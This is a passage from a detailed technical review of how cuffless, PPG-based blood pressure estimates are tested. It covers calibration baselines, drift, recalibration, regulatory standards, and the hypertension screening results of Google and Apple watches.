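Suppose a woman calibrates her watch at 128 mmHg, and a researcher then takes six reference readings on each of two days. The first day is quiet. On the second, she exercises in the morning and takes a strong blood pressure drug at noon. The table gives SBP in mmHg.

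| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, reference | 134 | 122 | 135 | 121 | 133 | 123 | |
| Watch | 127 | 129 | 129 | 126 | 127 | 128 | 6 |
| Last cuff reading | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 6 |
| Active day, reference | 150 | 146 | 152 | 110 | 108 | 104 | |
| Watch | 141 | 139 | 142 | 118 | 119 | 113 | 9 |
| Last cuff reading | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 21 |

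On the quiet day, the watch's error is 6 mmHg, but recording 128 mmHg every time would have given the same error, because the woman's pressure differed from 128 by only 6 mmHg on average. The watch did not track those changes. On the active day, its error is larger, at 9 mmHg, but the watch is useful because it detects both the rise and the fall. A study that reported only the watch's MAE would make the quiet day look like the better result.

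Mukkamala and colleagues (2021) used published studies and computer simulations to show how accuracy tests of cuffless devices can mislead. Potail and colleagues report that Mukkamala's group argued that the standard for cuff devices is unsuitable for cuffless ones. One reason, given in *A prototype photoplethysmography-based cuffless device shows promising results*, is that tests designed for cuffs take place at rest and over a short period. A resting person's pressure shortly after calibration is likely to be close to the calibration value, so a device could do well in such a test by repeating that value. Some companies have nevertheless relied on these tests to sell cuffless devices as validated.

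### What did the Aurora project find?

Microsoft Research's Aurora project tested calibrated estimates on an unusually large and varied group. MedTech Intelligence's *Tonometry Superior for Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring* reports 1,125 participants aged 21 to 85. They wore wrist devices that recorded an ECG, a PPG and a tonometry signal, which comes from a pressure sensor held against the artery. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* describes two laboratory visits at least 24 hours apart. Between the visits, some participants wore an automatic cuff that inflated every 30 minutes during the day and every hour at night.

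*Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* reports that models with waveform data were not significantly better than baseline models without it, whether the data came from PPG alone, PPG with an ECG, or tonometry with an ECG. According to *Developing technologies to assess vascular ageing*, errors were already above accepted limits one day after calibration. Microsoft reports that predictions were much better for young people with normal blood pressure, the group on which companies had mainly tested earlier devices.

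Accounts of the project differ on what the baseline used and how well tonometry did. The Alysis-001 paper describes the baseline as using only demographic data, but the October 2026 study describes Aurora's benchmarks as calibration-based, so the baseline probably also started from a cuff reading. MedTech Intelligence's summary of the original paper is more favourable to tonometry, reporting that tonometry features did better than both the other signals and the baselines. The PPG has no clear advantage in either account.

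*Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* measures how much the PPG contributes. Adewumi and Oladunni calibrated with the first three cuff readings and used 7,879 later readings from 653 Aurora participants. No participant was in both the training and test sets. Predicting the average of those three readings every time gave an SBP error of 9.79 mmHg. The table shows the errors, in mmHg, of models that also received other information.

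| Information besides the three cuff readings | Without time since calibration | With time since calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.02 | 8.43 |
| PPG | 8.97 | 8.11 |
| Posture and activity | 8.08 | 7.92 |
| PPG, posture and activity | 7.77 | 7.71 |

Adding the PPG to a model with no other inputs lowered the error by about 1 mmHg. Adding it to a model that already had the person's posture and activity lowered the error by only 0.3 mmHg, or by 0.2 mmHg if the model also had the time. So the PPG probably contributed mostly information about whether the person was resting or exercising, which a watch might get from its motion sensor.

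Time since calibration was informative partly because a laboratory session follows a schedule. If everyone exercises at about the same point in the session, a model can predict a rise in pressure from the elapsed time, which would not work in daily life. The posture and activity labels also came from the study protocol, whereas a watch would have to detect posture and activity itself and would make some mistakes.

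The PPG improved SBP estimates by 0.2 mmHg (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32), which is unlikely to be due to chance but is far too small to matter to a patient. For DBP, the improvement was 0.14 mmHg when the model knew the time and 0.09 mmHg when it did not, and the interval for the latter included zero.

These results are much less favourable to the PPG than those of Dias and colleagues. One possible reason is that fingertip signals from still, anaesthetised patients are cleaner than wrist signals. Another is that blood pressure changes more during surgery, which gives a network more to detect. The Dias network also learned from the full waveform, while the Aurora models used a small set of calculated features. Dias and colleagues did not test how accurately a model could estimate blood pressure from the calibration reading and the time alone.

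### Fine-tuning on a new patient's data

Another way to calibrate a network is to fine-tune it on data from the new patient. Slapničar, Mlakar and Luštrek (2019), in *Blood Pressure Estimation from Photoplethysmogram Using a Spectro-Temporal Deep Neural Network*, did this in a leave-one-subject-out experiment with 510 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III. They fine-tuned on 20% of each left-out patient's data and tested on the remaining 80%. The table gives the MAE in mmHg.

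| | SBP | DBP |
|---|---|---|
| Global baseline | 19.66 | 10.64 |
| Network without data from the patient | 15.41 | 12.38 |
| Network after fine-tuning | 9.43 | 6.88 |

Fine-tuning lowered the SBP error by 39%. Without it, the network was worse than the global baseline for DBP.

Like Potail and colleagues, Dias and colleagues list the 9.43 mmHg without mentioning the fine-tuning, and they place it among calibration-free methods. The original paper's abstract makes this mistake easy, because it gives the 9.43 mmHg as the result of a leave-one-subject-out experiment and mentions personalisation only in the next sentence. The results table is clear, and *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* reports both figures correctly.

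Slapničar and colleagues suggest that users could collect the fine-tuning data with a good cuff. Their dataset has about 700 hours of signal, or about 80 minutes per patient, so the 20% used for fine-tuning is about 16 minutes. That is roughly 200 five-second segments, each labelled from an arterial line. At the rate Samsung users calibrate with a cuff, collecting 200 readings would take about five years.

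The paper also does not state how the team selected the 20%. If the selection was random, many test segments came from just before or after a segment used for fine-tuning. The paper does not compare the results with a baseline that predicts each patient's own average. In PulseDB, which draws partly on the same archive, such a baseline would have an expected SBP error of about 9.5 to 10.7 mmHg, so much of the improvement to 9.43 mmHg could have come from learning each patient's usual level.

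Kim and Baek (2026), whose results appear in the October 2026 study, used even more data per person. They fine-tuned on 1,800 five-second segments from each patient, or two and a half hours of arterial-line data, and reported an SBP error of 3.53 mmHg on VitalDB. This result could be relevant to a hospital that removes a patient's arterial line and wants to continue monitoring with a PPG, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of a watch that a user calibrates with a cuff.

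Constantin, Aguet and colleagues (2025), in *Blood pressure estimation from photoplethysmography signals with and without calibration*, compared calibrated and calibration-free networks on a large database with substantial changes in blood pressure. They consider PPG a robust way to track these changes in unstable patients, but found important differences between the two approaches. They also note that frequent cuff recalibration makes a device less practical.

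### How many readings, and how recent?

Adewumi and Oladunni also varied the number of initial cuff readings, using the same 653 people and the same later measurements each time. The table gives the SBP error in mmHg.

| Initial cuff readings | Repeating their average | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.55 | 8.26 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 10.04 | 7.75 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 9.79 | 7.52 | 2.27 |

Using three cuff readings instead of one lowered the model's error by 0.73 mmHg and the baseline's by 0.76 mmHg. The extra readings gave a more accurate starting value, probably because averaging cancels some of the random variation between readings, but they did not help the model follow changes from that value. The model also received details of the laboratory protocol that a watch would not have, so its errors are lower than a watch could achieve.

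Using more recent readings made a bigger difference. In an earlier analysis of 168 Aurora participants, the team compared a model that always started from the initial readings with one that started from the latest cuff reading, which was sometimes only minutes old. The SBP error fell from 7.97 to 6.22 mmHg. Further changes to the model brought it down to 5.90 mmHg, so the more recent cuff reading accounted for about 84% of the total improvement. If a paper reported the 5.90 mmHg without explaining this, readers would credit the model with an improvement that came mostly from the cuff reading. The team had already used these 168 people during development, so the errors are probably a little too low.

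*Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* reports a separate test on VitalDB, in which the calibration readings are old and the pressure changes a lot. For each of 227 patients who were not in the training data, it used three arterial readings from early in the operation to calibrate estimates for the rest of it.

| Method | SBP error (mmHg) | DBP error (mmHg) |
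|---|---|---|
| Repeating the early reading | 25.29 | 13.10 |
| Adding time, age, sex and hypertension | 15.83 | 9.19 |
| Adding the PPG as well | 15.38 | 8.83 |

The final SBP error is 39% below that of the last-reading baseline, but slightly above the global baseline's error of 14.9 mmHg on the VitalDB part of PulseDB. This comparison is rough because the patients and the method of averaging differ, but it suggests that the calibrated model was hardly better than a prediction that ignores the patient. The model's error was 34 mmHg when the true SBP was 140 mmHg or higher. The team had only 55 patients for developing the model, so a larger training set might have produced a better one.

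A low error relative to the last-reading baseline can therefore mean that the reading was badly out of date. Researchers should also report a global baseline, even in a calibrated test.

The choice of test period matters too. The same study cites results for PPG2BP-Net, a calibrated network by Joung and colleagues (2023), on surgical patients who were not in its training data. Its SBP error was 7.99 mmHg for all 797 patients, but 5.53 mmHg for a subset of 629 tested from 20 minutes after the arterial line was inserted, when blood pressure may have been steadier.

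### Drift after calibration

A calibration can also go out of date while a person's blood pressure stays the same. Potail and colleagues list new medication and a tighter or looser strap among the possible causes. A device that still uses the old calibration will misread the changed signal as a change in pressure.

The pulse-timing equation gives an idea of the size of the effect. If a person's artery wall becomes 10% stiffer after calibration, the pulse wave travels faster at the same pressure. The device interprets the shorter travel time as a rise of

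$$\frac{\ln 1.1}{0.017} \approx 5.6 \text{ mmHg}$$

It will add this amount to every reading until the next calibration. The user can't easily notice, because the readings still look plausible.

Drift has to be measured over the whole period between calibrations, so Potail and colleagues recommend reporting the error as a function of time since calibration. Similarly, a US Food and Drug Administration spokesman told MDedge that a company must specify how long the readings of a cuff-calibrated device remain accurate, and must have tests to support this.

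Public data are not yet sufficient to answer the question well. In the Aurora data that Adewumi and Oladunni used, the readings came either within 44 minutes of calibration or 21 to 33 hours after it, which covers little more than the first day of a 28-day interval. Potail and colleagues know of no public dataset that follows people for weeks or months with repeated reference readings, several types of device and a record of skin tone.

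### Recalibrating when the pressure changes

If a fixed schedule leaves calibrations out of date, a device could prompt for a new cuff reading when it detects a change in blood pressure. The August 2026 study *Change Point--Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* tested this idea on PulseDB. Tae, Park and colleagues used an algorithm called PELT to find change points, the moments when a patient's blood pressure shifts to a new pattern. PELT needs the complete arterial recording, including the data after each change point, so it shows what ideal timing could achieve. For real-time use, they trained a second detector that relies only on the PPG.

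They tested two calibrated methods. PPG2BP-Net takes the latest reference reading and its PPG as extra inputs, while Test-Time Calibration (TTC) uses each new reading to update the network's parameters. They first gave both methods a reading every 120 minutes, then added readings at other times. The table gives the SBP error in mmHg.

| Readings added to the 120-minute schedule | Readings per recording | PPG2BP-Net | TTC |
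|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 9.33 | 11.28 |
| When SBP changed by more than 10 mmHg | 17.4 | 8.05 | 9.89 |
| At random times | 9.9 | 7.44 | 9.27 |
| At change points found by PELT | 9.8 | 5.84 | 8.97 |
| At random times, to match the PPG detector | 8.8 | 7.60 | 9.52 |
| At change points detected from the PPG | 8.8 | 7.27 | 9.24 |

PPG2BP-Net's error was 1.6 mmHg lower with ideally timed readings than with the same number of readings at random times. The paper concludes that timing matters at least as much as frequency. The results for the PPG detector, the only one a wearable device could use, do not support such a strong conclusion. The detector lowered PPG2BP-Net's error by 2.06 mmHg compared with the fixed schedule, but randomly timed readings lowered it by 1.73 mmHg, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from more readings. The proportion was similar for TTC.

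Timing helped somewhat in the unstable periods, when pressure was very high or very low. PPG2BP-Net's SBP error there was 10.93 mmHg with the fixed schedule, 8.06 with random readings and 7.76 with the PPG detector. With PELT's timing it was 6.73, so a better detector could be worth having.

The comparison has no baseline that simply repeats the last reading, which would be especially informative here. Blood pressure by definition stays fairly close to one level between two change points, so taking a reading just after each change point and repeating it until the next might do quite well, with a PPG needed only to decide when to take the readings. We therefore can't tell from PPG2BP-Net's 5.84 mmHg how much the network adds to the readings.

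### The European Society of Hypertension's tests

In 2023, the European Society of Hypertension published recommendations for testing cuffless devices. *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* describes them as a response to the problems that Aurora had revealed. The recommendations require evidence that a device can track changes in pressure. They include six tests, and the type of device determines which ones it must pass.

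| Test | What researchers compare with a reference | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Readings from people at rest | The device gets the level wrong |
| Device position | Readings with the sensor at different heights relative to the heart | The device mistakes a movement of the arm for a change in blood pressure |
| Treatment | The fall in pressure after patients take blood pressure drugs | The device misses the fall |
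| Awake/asleep | The difference between day and night | The device misses the usual drop during sleep |
| Exercise | The rise in pressure during exercise | The device misses the rise |
| Recalibration | Readings at the end of the period between calibrations | The calibration has gone out of date |

The recalibration test applies to devices that need cuff readings from each user. It checks for drift when drift should be greatest.

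The position test matters because many people calibrate while sitting and then wear the device all day. Potail and colleagues describe a commercial optical bracelet that met the usual limits when people sat with their wrist at heart level. The standard deviation of its error rose to about 10 mmHg when they lay down and about 12.5 mmHg when they stood.

Researchers have begun to use these tests. *Assessment of photoplethysmography-based blood pressure determinations* describes a study at a Dutch hospital that ran the recalibration, position and awake/asleep tests on a cuff-calibrated wristband, with separate groups for short-term and long-term monitoring. But Bustamante-Rodríguez and colleagues found that studies of cuffless devices followed a mixture of standards, some written for cuffs.

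A device that only repeated its last calibration could do well in the static test, but it would fail the awake/asleep test. In many people, blood pressure falls by about 10 to 20% during sleep. If one of them calibrates at 130 mmHg during the day, the repeated value would be about 13 to 26 mmHg too high during sleep.

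## What do calibration-free results say about clinical reliability?

A calibration-free test most closely matches a clinic, where almost every patient is new to the model. On that test, networks that estimate blood pressure from a PPG are not accurate enough to replace a cuff. The best network on new VitalDB patients had an SDE of 15.6 mmHg for SBP, almost twice the AAMI limit of 8 mmHg. Networks also tend to underestimate blood pressure most in people with hypertension (persistently high blood pressure), whom a clinic most needs to find.

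Watches do better at the narrower task of detecting hypertension. In a study that Google published in November 2026, an uncalibrated watch detected it about as well as a cuff measurement in a clinic. The watch combined several days of data into one classification per person and did not estimate individual readings.

### Why new patients are the fairer test, and still an easy one

A calibration-based error is an average over people whose data the network was trained on, which does not include a new patient whom a doctor fits with a PPG sensor. Testing more segments from the same people makes that average more precise, but no closer to the error for new patients.

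But PulseDB's new patients came from the same hospitals as its training patients, with the same sensors and quality check, and their average age was about 60. A patient in a waiting room may be 35, wear the sensor on the wrist and have just climbed the stairs. In the external tests described earlier, SBP errors reached almost 45 mmHg.

A bad calibration-free result is more informative than a good one, because a network that fails on new patients from its own hospital is unlikely to work in a less familiar setting. After a good result, the network still needs an external test.

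### What accuracy does a blood pressure device need?

The international standard for cuff devices, ISO 81060-2, also includes the AAMI limits of ±5 mmHg for the mean error and 8 mmHg for the standard deviation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends the same limits for cuffless devices in a January 2026 draft guidance, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*.

These limits are not especially strict. If the errors are normally distributed, a device with no bias and a standard deviation of 8 mmHg is wrong by more than 10 mmHg in 21% of readings. Adding a bias of 5 mmHg raises the share to 30%. The standard's second criterion restricts this combination by lowering the permitted standard deviation as the mean error grows.

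Another standard, IEEE 1708a-2019, was written for cuffless devices and grades them by the size of their errors. Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues give the grades as follows:

- **A:** 5 mmHg or less
- **B:** more than 5 and up to 6 mmHg
- **C:** more than 6 and up to 7 mmHg
- **D:** more than 7 mmHg

The table compares the VitalDB results from earlier sections with both standards, using the MAE for the grades. The comparison is only rough, because a formal test has its own rules for choosing participants and taking reference readings.

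| | SDE, SBP (mmHg) | MAE, SBP (mmHg) | MAE, DBP (mmHg) | IEEE grade, SBP / DBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network, new patients | 15.6 | above 12 | about 8 | D / D |
| Best network, familiar patients | 11.4 | 7.99 | 5.09 | D / B |
| Per-patient baseline | 14.3 | 10.72 | 5.78 | D / B |

No result in the table meets the 8 mmHg limit, even when the network trained on hundreds of segments from each test patient. A network would have to remove about 82% of the global baseline's error variance to meet the limit on VitalDB, where SBP has a standard deviation of 18.9 mmHg. The best network removed 32% on new patients.

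The last row also shows a weakness in the grades. The per-patient baseline doesn't use the PPG but still earns a B for DBP, because DBP changes little within a patient. Separately, the FDA does not believe that the 2014 version of the IEEE standard gives a statistical justification for its acceptance criteria, and it advises companies to use the ISO criteria instead.

### Results on PulseDB's AAMI test

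PulseDB's AAMI test has more very high and very low pressures than its calibration-free test. The table gives the errors of four networks that Moulaeifard and colleagues trained on the combined data, separately for each test. Each cell gives the MAE for SBP and then DBP, in mmHg.

| | Calibration-free test | AAMI test |
|---|---|---|
| Global baseline | 16.48 / 9.75 | 25.48 / 17.29 |
| Inception1D | 13.71 / 8.27 | 18.21 / 13.83 |
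| LeNet1D | 13.88 / 8.52 | 18.57 / 13.36 |
| XResNet1d101 | 13.97 / 8.51 | 19.38 / 14.04 |
| XResNet1d50 | 14.12 / 8.57 | 20.49 / 15.11 |

The networks' SBP errors are 4 to 6 mmHg higher on the AAMI test than on the other test, but the global baseline's error is 9 mmHg higher. The networks' errors are therefore 20 to 29% lower than the baseline's on the AAMI test, compared with 14 to 17% lower on the other test, so their higher errors don't mean they got less information from the signal. They can partly distinguish very high pressures from normal ones, but the pressures vary so widely that large errors remain.

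Most of the networks' estimates on the AAMI test were also too low. The mean error was typically below −10 mmHg, and for some models below −15 mmHg, whereas on the other PulseDB tests it was generally within ±5 mmHg. A network can therefore meet the AAMI limit for mean error on the calibration-free test but far exceed it on a group with more hypertension.

The errors also vary too much. If XResNet1d101's errors on the AAMI test are roughly normal with a mean of −10 mmHg, its MAE of 19.38 mmHg implies a standard deviation of about 22 mmHg. With a mean of −15 mmHg, the standard deviation would be about 19 mmHg. Both are more than twice the limit.

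### Why high pressures come out too low

Moulaeifard and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the difference in blood pressure between the training data and the AAMI test. As in the earlier example of label shift, a network leans towards the pressures that were common in training, and a short calculation shows by how much. If the estimates account for a share $R^2$ of the variance, and estimates and pressures are jointly normal, the average estimate for people whose true pressure is $y$ is

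$$E[\hat{y} \mid y] = \mu + R^2\,(y - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average pressure in the training data. With a perfect signal, $R^2$ is 1 and the average estimate is right. With a useless signal, $R^2$ is 0 and everyone gets $\mu$. In between, the network pulls every estimate towards the average, and the people furthest from the average get the largest errors.

On VitalDB, $\mu$ is about 115.5 mmHg and the best network's $R^2$ on new patients was about 0.32. For readings with a true SBP of 160 mmHg, the average estimate would be

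$$115.5 + 0.32 \times (160 - 115.5) \approx 130 \text{ mmHg}$$

These readings from the network would be 30 mmHg too low on average, and only about one in eight would be 140 mmHg or higher.

The same formula roughly predicts the bias on the AAMI test. SBP there averages 131.5 mmHg, 12.9 mmHg above the training average. With an $R^2$ of about 0.3, the estimates should be about 9 mmHg too low on average, close to the bias Moulaeifard and colleagues found.

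The underestimation comes from a weak signal, which rescaling the estimates can't strengthen. Stretching them away from $\mu$ would correct the average but also enlarge their random errors. For the VitalDB network, the standard deviation of the error would rise from 15.6 to about 28 mmHg, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone.

### How a small average error can hide missed hypertension

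The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed a plot that shows this pattern. Each point is one reading, with the average of the estimate and the reference on the horizontal axis and the error on the vertical axis. One line marks the mean error, or bias, and two more mark the limits of agreement. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of the points fall between the limits.

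Suppose a watch gives these SBP estimates for eight people, in mmHg:

| Reference | Estimate | Average of the two | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 117 | 107.5 | +19 |
| 106 | 118 | 112 | +12 |
| 112 | 121 | 116.5 | +9 |
| 118 | 123 | 120.5 | +5 |
| 122 | 122 | 122 | 0 |
| 128 | 126 | 127 | −2 |
| 146 | 130 | 138 | −16 |
| 162 | 135 | 148.5 | −27 |

Two of the eight people have an SBP above 140 mmHg, and the watch reads below 140 mmHg for both, with an average error of −21.5 mmHg. The overall mean error of exactly 0 and the correlation of 0.99 hide these errors. On a Bland–Altman plot, the points would slope downwards from left to right, showing that the watch overestimates low pressures and underestimates high ones.

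The limits of agreement here are ±29.6 mmHg, so the standard deviation is large enough to reveal a problem even without the plot. In other studies, an acceptable standard deviation can hide large errors in a subgroup. Suppose that 95% of the readings in a larger study have errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, and the other 5% come from people with severe hypertension, whose blood pressure the device always underestimates by 22 mmHg. The overall mean error is then −1.1 mmHg and the standard deviation is 7.6 mmHg. The device would meet the 5 mmHg limit for the mean and the 8 mmHg limit for the standard deviation while failing everyone with severe hypertension.

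The best VitalDB network had limits of agreement of ±30.55 mmHg for SBP on new patients. If its estimates had no bias, an estimate of 130 mmHg would mean the true pressure is probably between 99 and 161 mmHg. A doctor could not use that range to decide whether someone needs treatment.

### Can a device show how uncertain it is?

A device could display such a range next to each estimate. One way to calculate it is conformal prediction, which *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* applies to the Aurora data. In its simplest form, a researcher sets aside some labelled readings, calculates the absolute error on each, and finds the value $q$ that 95% of these errors don't exceed. The interval for a new reading is then

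$$[\hat{y} - q,\ \hat{y} + q]$$

This method does not assume normally distributed errors, but the new readings must resemble those set aside. If the researcher sets aside readings from patients the model has already seen, the intervals will be too narrow for new patients. The same can happen when the device moves to another hospital.

The 95% coverage is also an average over all patients. In the VitalDB example, an interval of ±30.55 mmHg would contain the true pressure about 95% of the time overall, but only about half the time when the true SBP is 160 mmHg. An interval with correct overall coverage can therefore still mislead the patients at greatest risk.

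### How do commercial devices perform?

Most of the evidence on commercial devices comes from tests at rest or from calibrated products. Potail and colleagues note that few of these devices have been validated at all. *Blood Pressure Watches 2026* (2026), a review on the sports watch site the5krunner, summarises the American Heart Association's December 2025 scientific statement on cuffless devices. According to the statement, FDA clearance does not mean that a cuffless device has passed the clinical tests needed to establish its accuracy in everyday use.

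Aktiia's cuff-calibrated wristband performed very differently in two tests. When people sat still, its readings had almost no average bias against a cuff. Another study followed patients whose blood pressure drugs had changed. Their SBP fell by about 19.7 mmHg according to a home cuff, but by only about 1.0 mmHg according to the band. A doctor relying on the band would have concluded that the treatment had failed. The band also recorded a smaller drop during sleep than ambulatory monitoring, in which a person wears a cuff that inflates at intervals over a day and night.

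The 2025 AHA and American College of Cardiology hypertension guideline cites the medication study and rates cuffless devices "No Benefit" for diagnosing or managing hypertension until they become more precise and reliable.

Blood pressure is harder to estimate without calibration, but some companies now sell devices that don't use it. Vital Signals launched its Signal Ring in July 2026 and promises SBP and DBP readings with no cuff at all. Vargas (2026), in *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise Apple and Oura*, notes that the ring has no FDA clearance and that its clinical results are unpublished. The company reports a mean error of −0.3 mmHg in a study of 451 people and says the ring meets the numerical threshold in ISO 81060-2. The mean error is weak evidence by itself, because even a global baseline can have a mean error close to zero.

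### Detecting hypertension without estimating each reading

Apple and Google avoid the problem of individual readings by addressing the simpler question of whether a person probably has hypertension. The need for such screening is large. Potail and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that 1.4 billion adults aged 30 to 79 had hypertension in 2024 and that almost half of them did not know it.

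Google Research's *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors* announced the company's system on 5 November 2026, together with a paper in *Nature*. The system uses two sensors already in the Pixel Watch 3. One records the PPG, and the other is an accelerometer that picks up the tiny recoil of the body with each heartbeat. IT之家's *谷歌AI新研究* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the main steps:

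1. A convolutional network trains on more than 490,000 hours of watch data without any blood pressure labels.
2. The trained network turns each 15 seconds of signal into a list of features.
3. The system averages these features over several days, which smooths out brief disturbances.
4. A logistic regression combines the averages with the person's height and outputs a probability of sustained hypertension.

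Height stands in for the length of the arteries, which affects how long the pulse takes to travel. The user never sees a value in mmHg.

The training data came from 2,109 people. According to 虎嗅's *加个AI功能，旧款智能手表就能测血压？* (2026), the network first learned to judge which recordings belong to the same person. Record-wise tests are misleading because a network can recognise people it was trained on, but learning to recognise people is useful here. Features that are stable within a person and differ between people are good candidates for estimating someone's usual blood pressure. As long as the final test uses new people, the network cannot get the answer by recognising someone from the training data.

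### The trial and its results

Google tested the system in a prospective trial at five US centres, with 196 participants who had no history of cardiovascular disease and took no blood pressure drugs. The reference was 24-hour ambulatory monitoring, a much better measure of usual pressure than a single clinic visit. The researchers also compared the watch with a standard clinic cuff measurement.

Sensitivity is the share of people with hypertension who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct.

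| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 65.8% | 90.0% | 80.6% |
| Clinic cuff | 55.3% | 90.0% | 77.8% |

These percentages match a group of 76 people with hypertension and 120 without. In such a group, the watch would have detected 50 of the 76 and the clinic cuff 42, with 12 false alarms each. 赵 (2026), in *智能手表也能检测高血压了*, reports that this small difference was not statistically significant. With 76 people, a 95% interval for the watch's sensitivity runs from about 55% to 75%.

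The watch performed as well as the clinic cuff partly because a single clinic measurement is a poor guide to a person's usual blood pressure. The clinic measurement missed almost half of the people with hypertension. Matching its performance is useful for screening, but does not make the watch as accurate as a cuff for measuring blood pressure at a given moment.

The researchers also tested the watch as a second check on people whose first result was high. Its positive predictive value was 96.7%, its sensitivity 78.4% and its specificity 90.9%. These percentages are consistent with a group of as few as 48 people, only 11 of them without hypertension, so the specificity could reflect a single false positive. IT之家 describes the watch as comparable to several days of cuff readings at home. 虎嗅 reports that the home readings did better in this second check but produced more false positives.

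The predictive values depend on how common hypertension is. About 39% of the trial participants had it. If the watch screened 1,000 people, 100 of whom had undetected hypertension, it would flag 66 of those 100 and 90 people without it. About 42% of the alerts would be correct, and 34 people with hypertension would receive no alert.

The journalist Mehta (2026) reports in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes* that Google released a blood pressure trends feature for the Pixel Watch 3 and newer models on 24 September 2026. IT之家 writes that the system in the *Nature* paper is the core technology behind this feature. 虎嗅 describes the system as still at the research stage, which does not fit the September release.

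### Apple's alerts

The Apple Watch analyses 30 days of PPG data and alerts users whose signals suggest hypertension. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) summarises an evaluation against home blood pressure monitoring, in which the alerts had a sensitivity of 41.2% and a specificity of 92.3%. These figures are not directly comparable with Google's because the participants and the reference differed.

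An alert changes the odds of hypertension more than the absence of one does. The positive likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with hypertension who get an alert divided by the share of people without it who get one, is 5.35. The same calculation for people who get no alert gives 0.64. Multiplying the odds of hypertension before the result by the matching ratio gives the odds afterwards.

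According to the5krunner, an alert raises the probability of hypertension for someone over 60 from 45% to 81%, while getting no alert lowers it only to about 34%. University of Utah Health (2026) warns that people who get no alert may feel reassured and skip a cuff measurement that would have detected their hypertension.

### Why classifying a person is a different task

A device that displays blood pressure has to estimate all three terms in the earlier equation: the population mean $\mu$, the patient's difference $a_i$ from that mean, and the momentary change $w_{ij}$. A hypertension detector only has to determine whether $\mu + a_i$ is above a threshold, so it can ignore $w_{ij}$.

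It can also average away much of its own error. Suppose that a device's error has a constant part for each person, with standard deviation $\tau$, and a part that varies independently between readings, with standard deviation $s$. The error in the average of $n$ readings then has the variance

$$\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

If $\tau$ is 10 mmHg and $s$ is 12 mmHg, a single reading has an error standard deviation of 15.6 mmHg, the same as the best network's on new VitalDB patients. Averaging 100 readings reduces it to 10.1 mmHg. More readings would hardly help, because averaging cannot remove an error that stays constant across readings, such as one caused by unusually stiff arteries.

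A remaining error of 10 mmHg would still exceed the AAMI limit. It matters less for classification, because a person whose average is 25 mmHg above the threshold will usually still be classified as above it. Most misclassified people will be close to the threshold.

Averaging removes all information about changes in blood pressure, so the system cannot detect whether a drug lowered someone's pressure this morning or whether their pressure is dangerously high now. Google's sensitivity and specificity therefore provide no evidence that a PPG can support those uses. The large errors on individual PulseDB readings, in turn, do not rule out screening.

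### What do US regulators require?

The FDA's draft guidance covers devices that measure blood pressure without a cuff. It is a set of recommendations, not binding rules. The FDA issued it for public comment and advises companies to discuss each new device with the agency before testing. It describes three tests:

| Test | When the FDA recommends it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Static | For every device that gives a blood pressure value | Accuracy at rest, soon after setup |
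| Stability | For devices that start from a known blood pressure or remember an earlier state | Accuracy until the end of the period stated on the label |
| Change | For the devices in the row above, and for those that use personal details such as age or weight for calibration | Accuracy after blood pressure has risen or fallen |

The FDA recommends at least 85 participants aged 21 to 50, and at least 85 more for each special group, such as people over 50 or people with an irregular heart rhythm. Each of three skin tone ranges should include at least a quarter of the participants. In the change test, at least 30% of the SBP readings should be 15 mmHg or more above the starting value, and at least 30% should be 15 mmHg or more below it. A device has to meet the ISO limits in each test and each group separately.

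This list requires much stronger evidence than most cuffless products have, but it leaves a gap for calibration-free devices. A device that needs no cuff reading, stores no past data and uses no personal details would need only the static test. It could pass by estimating each person's usual blood pressure well, without showing that it tracks a fall in pressure after a drug. The FDA does say that uses such as exercise or sleep may require further tests.

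A company can also avoid these tests by selling its product for wellness. Under a 2026 FDA policy quoted in National Law Review, a product that outputs blood pressure may count as a general wellness product if the output is "intended solely for wellness uses" and the product meets several other conditions. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* gives the same account.

In July 2025, the FDA sent the fitness company Whoop a warning letter about its nightly blood pressure estimates. Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance* quotes the agency's argument that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension". *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA dropped the matter in June 2026, after Whoop changed the feature. The agency's decision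 concerned how Whoop presents the feature, so it is not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

*FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, October 2026) reported that the FDA had cleared a ring from Happy Health that needs no cuff calibration. In a trial of 85 patients, the company compared the ring with arterial lines, the reference that the FDA recommends for continuous devices. If the ring met the ISO limits on unseen patients, its SDE was at most about half that of the best VitalDB network.

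Yesil's article gives neither a mean error nor a standard deviation, so readers cannot check this. It also treats clearance as confirmation that the ring measures accurately, which the AHA statement warns against. Patients with arterial lines are usually lying still in a hospital, so a trial with them does not show how well the ring works on someone who is walking, asleep at home or starting a new drug.

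## How should a study split its patients and report its errors?

The right split depends on the claim the researchers want to make. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that test data should resemble the new cases the model will be used on. The table applies this rule to four claims that researchers might make in a blood pressure study.

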